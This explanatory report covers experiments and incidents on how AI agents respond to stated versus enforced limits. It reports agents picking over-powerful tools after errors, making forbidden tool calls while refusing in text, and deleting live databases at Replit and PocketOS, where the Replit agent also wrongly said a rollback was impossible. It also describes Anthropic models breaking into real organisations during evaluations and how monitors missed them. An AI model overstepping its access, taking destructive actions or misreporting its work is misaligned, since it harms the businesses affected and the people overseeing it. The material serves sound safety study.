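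## Experiments on how models and users respond to declared limits

Other experiments have studied how agents choose among the tools that an enforced limit permits, and how people decide where to set that limit. Several record which tools models pick when some are more powerful than the task requires, and in one, people write the rules themselves.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

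Suppose the shop's agent can correct a customer's address with either of two tools. One edits a single order, and the other writes directly to the order database, skipping the first tool's checks and log entries. The shop has authorised both, so a host that checks only tool names will allow either. Choosing the database tool is over-privilege, and a mistake with it could damage every order.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks, to measure how often models use over-powerful tools when weaker ones would do. Each task comes with three standard tools and three over-powerful ones, and any of the six can finish it. Two language models and human reviewers checked this, because using a powerful tool is reasonable if the weaker ones can't do the job.

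The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent has up to five turns to retry the tool, try another or stop. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent uses an over-powerful tool before trying all three standard ones.

Six of the eleven models tested picked an over-powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made this choice much more likely. GPT-5.2 picked an over-powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one standard tool and in 35 tasks after trying two.

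Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce their over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after safety training with AgentAlign. The training cut a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A Mistral model's over-privileged use fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. The tasks in ToolPrivBench, which measures over-privileged use, are legitimate, and learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach a model which tool to use for them.

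### Showing the model each tool's privilege

In ToolPrivBench, a model has to infer each tool's power from its name and description. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added explicit labels. They ran all 544 tasks on eight models in October 2026, under five conditions:

- no extra information;
- a label on each tool, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10";
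- an instruction in the system prompt to use the least privilege necessary and, after an error, to retry or try other tools at the same level first;
- both the labels and the instruction;
- a control label in the same format that gave the tool's typical response time.

No software enforced the labels. A language model wrote them without being told which tools the benchmark classed as over-powerful. An independent human rater chose the same class (read, write or administer) for 82% of the 150 tools they rated.

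The privilege labels significantly reduced the benchmark's main score on seven models, by 3.3 to 19.3 percentage points. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, started at 1.5% and had little room to improve. The response-time labels didn't significantly reduce the score on any model and raised it on two, so the improvement came from the information about privilege rather than the extra text.

#### Delayed escalation

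The main score ignores an over-powerful tool if the agent has already tried each standard tool once. But in these tasks every standard tool works on the second call, so the agent never needs the powerful one. Parkinson and colleagues therefore counted late use separately. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model whose main score the labels reduced most:

| Model given | Powerful tool used early | Powerful tool used only after trying all standard ones | Finished with standard tools alone | Not finished |
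|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing extra | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

The labels halved early use of over-powerful tools, but most of the early uses they prevented became late uses. In one task, the agent had to publish an article. Without labels, it switched to an over-powerful tool after one standard tool returned an error. With labels, it switched to the same tool only after all three standard tools had returned errors. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked.

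The share of tasks finished with standard tools alone gives a less flattering view of the labels across all eight models:

| Model | Nothing extra | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
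| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

On six models, labels alone changed this share by less than three points. Combining them with the instruction worked best on five models, while GPT-5.2 and Claude did better with the instruction alone. Llama did worse in every condition with added text, partly because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

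In most tasks, Claude tried each standard tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the problem instead of choosing a powerful tool. The benchmark counts these tasks as unfinished, which lowers Claude's figures, but the shop might prefer this outcome to an unnecessary write to the database.

#### Failures and wrong labels

Most over-privileged tool use was a response to errors. When the researchers removed the errors, Qwen3-8B used an over-powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks, even without labels or the instruction. With errors, it used one early in 56.6%. The researchers ran this comparison only on the three smaller models, and Llama's rate was the same with or without errors.

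The cost labels in this experiment perfectly separated standard tools from over-powerful ones in every task, but labels in real deployments would probably be less accurate. To test less accurate labels, the team replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers in a set of 100 tasks. Most of the benefit remained on the two smaller Qwen models.

That helps if labels contain honest mistakes, but it also means a model can follow a wrong label. The protection therefore depends on who writes the labels, as with MCP's annotations. Parkinson and colleagues say labels should come from a source that the model's input can't change. They ran each condition only once, with simulated tools.

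### Training agents towards least privilege

Yang and colleagues took another approach, changing the model itself. They trained three small Qwen models in two stages. The models first learned from worked examples that compared tools' privileges and treated temporary errors as a reason to retry. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for finishing with standard tools and penalized them most for using an over-powerful tool without trying a standard one. Qwen3-8B's rate on ToolPrivBench fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, while its scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

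In ToolPrivBench the powerful tool is never necessary, but in real work it sometimes is. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, therefore set a sufficient level of authority for each task. Their software scores every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority:

- changing data;
- running programs;
- reaching outside the environment;
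- reading secrets;
- affecting a broad range of things;
- leaving lasting effects.

It scores an action once from the proposed command and again from what the command did, and keeps the higher score. For each kind of authority, it then calculates

excess = max(0, highest score during the run − score the task needs)

The training reward rises when the agent completes the task with evidence and falls when it uses more authority than the task requires. For example, an agent asked to read a bug report and suggest a patch doesn't need to change any data, so editing the program counts as excess even if the edit is correct. Writing to a database isn't excess when the task is to copy information into it and the write is necessary.

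Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 tasks. On 500 other tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. About 30 of the 34 points gained came from completing more tasks, and the rest came from a drop in runs that succeeded with excess authority, from 4.6% to 0.8%.

The 98.5% also comes from the best of three training runs. The researchers chose that run using 206 of the final 500 tasks, on which it scored 97.6% and the other two scored about 86%. Because those 206 tasks also counted toward the final result, the 98.5% is probably somewhat optimistic.

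The training transferred poorly to ToolPrivBench at first. Tu and Tu then gave the model 400 more tasks, half of them written in the style of that benchmark:

| Model | ToolPrivBench rate | Rate with a least-privilege instruction |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| after 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| after 400 more | 38.1% | 26.7% |

Even with the additional training and an instruction, the agent used an unnecessary powerful tool early in more than a quarter of tasks. Tu and Tu recommend using this training alongside permission checks and sandboxes, and acknowledge that it can't provide the same guarantees.

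### Refusing in text while making the call

The shop might check whether a rule is working by looking for refusals in its agent's replies. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether a model that refuses in text also avoids making the forbidden tool call. In February 2026 they gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then asked for protected data, often using jailbreaks. Fixed code recorded every forbidden call.

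The researchers used three system prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to verify authorisation before calling any tool, and one that encouraged it to use tools. Even when told to verify authorisation, models made a forbidden call and then refused in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with that prompt. All six models did this at least once.

The worst case was GPT-5.2 with the prompt that encouraged tool use. It made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) in which it refused. The comparison uses the final reply, so in some of these runs the model may have fetched the data and then declined to reveal it, which might prevent a leak but couldn't undo an action such as a refund.

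The wording of the system prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with the neutral prompt, 73% with the safety instruction and 16% with encouragement to use tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided them in 80% of neutral runs, but mainly because it made no tool calls in 74% of those runs. In neutral runs with at least one tool call, each model avoided forbidden calls only between 11% and 24% of the time.

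#### Whether run-time rules deter attempts

In some runs, Cartagena and Teixeira's software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. With the neutral prompt, personal data appeared in the model's reply 6 to 31 percentage points less often, depending on the model. But the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the software. The researchers detected no deterrent effect, though they could have missed one smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points.

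However, the experiment could hardly have detected whether models attempt fewer forbidden calls when they know that software will block them. Nobody told the models that software was enforcing rules, so a model could learn this only when the software denied a call. By then, the run already counted as containing a forbidden attempt.

One recorded run suggests that this knowledge could backfire. Claude identified a request as a jailbreak in its reasoning, but then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The software blocked the attempts. A single example doesn't show how common this behavior is, but it would be dangerous if the tools had no such controls.

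### Asking people to write the rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways for people to control an agent. In August 2026, 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

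One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had decided in advance which actions could run automatically. It sent 10 actions to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group wrote a policy before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

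| | Approval of each action | Automatic review | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The written policies blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automatic review, after statistical adjustment. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how well the system protected them.

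#### Why written policies protected less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule leaves the decision until the agent proposes the action, so most overreach still came down to how the participant answered a prompt:

| Rule covering the action | Overreach proposed | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
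| allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. If they had approved prompts at the same rate as the first group, the written policies would have blocked about as much overreach as approving each action individually.

It is unclear why the policy group approved more. Participants who chose "never" didn't see prompts for that category, so the prompts may have gone disproportionately to more permissive people. But this can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all overreach went ahead in the policy group, counting actions that "never" rules covered, compared with 40% when people approved each action. Writing rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't collect their reasons.

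"Ask" was a sensible choice for some categories, such as spending money. The assistant had to pay for a ride to the airport, but it also proposed travel insurance that nobody had requested. "Allow" would have permitted both, while "never" would have blocked the ride along with the insurance. For private information, however, "never" would have blocked only overreach. Participants couldn't know this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

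More specific rules might help. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, the system could propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. For the shop, the rule "ask about refunds" sends every refund to an employee, while "allow refunds up to $50 on orders less than 30 days old, and never allow other refunds" settles each decision in advance.

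Even a "never" rule depends on software recognising the actions it covers. For the user study, Yan assigned each action to a category by hand. She also built a program that sorts tools into categories from their names, descriptions and schemas. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

#### How far the result applies

Yan recruited US residents through UserTesting, an online research service, and excluded people who worked in the software industry. Participants received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes, with no real money or private data at stake. The shop's employees would know their work better and face real consequences, but they would also answer prompts for months.

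The three systems differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan assigned the last recruits only to the policy group, although the result was similar without them. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the policy group still differed reliably from the group with approval of each action, but no longer from the group with automatic review.

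### Approval habits

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped reviews when short of time. Repeated approvals may therefore reflect fatigue or deadlines, and a system that treats them as preferences could learn to allow actions the user never properly considered.

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code accepted about 93% of permission prompts, according to Tu and Tu. This doesn't show how many approvals were careless, since most of the proposed actions may have been fine. Anthropic then introduced a mode in which classifiers make many of these decisions. In Anthropic's own test, the classifiers missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Outside testers reported a miss rate of up to 81% in a stress test.

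Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had enabled automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script may show only the script's name, so the user approves the code without seeing it. These figures come from reported cases, so they don't measure how often approval fails in ordinary use.

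### What a limit does when it is only read

Reading a limit may change a model's choices, but how much depends on the model, the rest of the prompt and whether a tool has just failed. An "ask" rule guarantees only that a person is asked for approval, so the protection depends on their answer. Labels and approval prompts may still be worth adding where the agent or the employee has to use judgment. But if no task at the shop requires direct access to the order database, the shop should remove the tool that provides it or have the host refuse calls to that tool, so that protection doesn't depend on the agent or a tired employee making the right choice each time.

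## Incident reports in which a stated limit did not hold

In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, an agent was given written instructions or information about its limits, but its tools allowed it to exceed them. In two of them, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. The third happened during Anthropic's tests of its models.

### Replit: a freeze typed by the user

Replit sells an online platform where people build software with a coding agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, used it to build an app around a database of business contacts. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze", wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

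The code freeze seems to have been an instruction to the model, with no lock on the database to enforce it. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, although Fortune describes the freeze as a protective measure on the system, which suggests a setting. Lemkin had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval, and SFist (2025) reports that screenshots he posted mention a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced only after the incident that the company was working on a mode for planning without risk to the code.

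Developers usually keep a development database, where mistakes are harmless, separate from the production database, which holds the live data. Masad acknowledged that a Replit agent "in development" had deleted data from production, which means its tools could reach the live data.

Replit began automatically separating the development and production databases that weekend. In a post that NDTV reproduces, Masad said this would prevent such deletions "categorically". The separation should work as long as an agent in development has no credentials for production. The company also improved its rollback system, which restores earlier versions of a database. The planning mode would be an enforced limit only if it removed the agent's tools for making changes.

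The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but according to LatestLY, he later posted that the rollback had worked. The agent's statement that it "panicked" also warrants caution, because the model generated that explanation when Lemkin questioned it, and it isn't a record of what caused the deletion.

### PocketOS: a token with access to everything

PocketOS makes software for running car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It responded by deleting a storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

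Crane says limits were stated in two places, Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. Both were written instructions to the model. The clearest rule he quotes prohibits destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Software that enforced this rule exactly as written would have allowed the deletion, because the rule doesn't cover requests to a hosting provider.

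The agent could delete the volume because it found an API token, a string that works like a password, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had account-wide access, the broadest level Railway offers. A list of the agent's tools would have shown nothing unusual, since a coding agent normally reads files and runs commands.

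The shop would face the same risk if its payment provider's key were in a file the agent could read. The agent could use the shell to contact the payment provider directly, and the refund server's $200 maximum would not apply.

#### Whether a narrower token would have helped

Crane claims that Railway's tokens have no scopes and that each one is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single workspace or project existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

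Both may be partly right. The scopes Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, down to one environment in one project, and a token confined to the test environment couldn't have deleted production data. Crane also wanted limits on which operations a token can perform. PocketOS may have needed its token to manage the domains of its live service, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary token that can change domains in production without also being able to delete volumes there. He does mention finer permissions for outside applications that connect through a user's Railway login.

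#### What Railway changed

Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, so a user could change their mind, but the API, which the agent used, deleted immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. Crane initially restored a three-month-old copy of PocketOS's data, and his customers had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

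Even with the delay, an agent with the same token can schedule the deletion of a production database, and the delay helps only if someone notices within two days. A delay would also help less with the shop's emails, because holding each one for two days would make the support agent nearly useless.

Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, stores none on disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. These limits address the fault in this case. But an agent connected to that server could still find an old token in a file and bypass the server, much as this one bypassed the dashboard. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection when he claims that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

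### Anthropic: tests with an open internet connection

Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In some exercises set up by Irregular, a contractor, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was reachable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection.

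Anthropic searched its records in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. In September it added a seventh run, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

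| Model | Real systems affected | Response to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | mostly described them as part of the simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | took credentials and data from a company that shared the fictional target's name | recognised the company as real and continued |
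| internal research model | broke into one company's application | stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| early Claude Opus 4.6 | broke into third parties' systems | not yet analysed in depth |

The sentence about internet access described the environment, and nobody had checked that it was true. It also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope, so the models had no explicit rule against attacking anything else they could reach.

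This case differs from the other two because Anthropic had meant to put a ceiling on what the model could do. If the network block had been in place, the model's reasoning about the internet would have mattered much less. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Isolation can fail too. In the OpenAI case, the models escaped a closed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in its software. In the Anthropic case, the connection was already open, so the models did not need to exploit a flaw.

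#### How long a reminder lasted

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models' written reasoning described the internet as simulated. In September, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from its run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the system as real for only about 1% of actions.

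The researchers also replayed parts of the run with an added message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took between reading the message and reaching the point where it had acted harmfully:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| no reminder | 0% |

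The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a rule stated only at the start would be much further back than three turns. The experiment doesn't show what such a rule would have achieved, because the replays began when the model was already well into its attack. A clear scope at the start might have kept it from attacking at all. But a rule that the shop's agent follows in the first few turns may not work as well late in a long conversation.

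#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its own tests now include a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

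Anthropic also asked outside testers to commit to several practices:

- Run each test in a sandbox without internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
- State which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").
- Confirm that the exercise can be solved, because agents often look elsewhere when the target is offline.
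- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

The change of wording removes a false statement from the prompt, but only the sandbox and the monitor can stop a call.

Anthropic tested its monitors on transcripts of the first three incidents. The classifier from Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests the gap arose because the internal model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier has instructions to permit.

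Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. That rose to about 50% when the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. For the internal model, though, the monitor would have missed the incident without the reasoning, because it flagged the incident only where the model's reasoning described the harm. An operator using a language model as a guardrail could run it on transcripts both with and without the agent's reasoning.

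Anthropic says its new blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably. It built the monitors after the incidents, so this is only weak evidence that they would catch other kinds of failure. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate, initially for eight weeks.

### Incident reports as evidence

A single well-documented incident can show that a type of failure occurs. Masad said the Replit deletion "should never be possible", and Crane quotes Railway's chief executive saying that the PocketOS deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Both deletions happened, so each company had been wrong about what its systems would prevent. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, says of OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in July that two cases don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

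Incident reports don't show how often a failure occurs. For Replit and PocketOS, nobody has reported how many other agents worked under similar instructions without deleting anything. Anthropic's first search did have a total, and it found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the total covers runs in which Anthropic thought the model *could* have reached the internet, and the risk was probably much higher in those where the connection was open and the intended target was unreachable. The search also missed an incident.

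Some failures are never discovered. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic began looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure. A deleted database is easy to notice, but if the shop's agent wrongly refunds $40, the shop may never find out, let alone publish a report.

Successful controls are even less visible. If a hosting provider refuses a deletion because the token lacks permission, the customer keeps the database and has little reason to write about it. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of published incidents how many calls a control has stopped, or whether enforced limits fail less often than written ones. Logs of refused calls would help, but someone would have to work out which ones would have done harm.

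The people who write these reports also have a stake in whom readers blame. Crane holds Cursor and Railway responsible and had contacted lawyers, while Abdelwahab works for Railway and promotes its products. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so an approval prompt may have been missing, or someone may have clicked through it. Anthropic was investigating its own models and changed its explanation within six weeks.

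The reports are more reliable about what the agents could access than about why they acted. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about Railway's token system, but they agree that this token could delete the production volume. Anthropic revised its account of the models' reasoning but not its finding that the internet connection was open. Before an agent starts work, an operator can inspect the scope of each token the agent can read and try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox.
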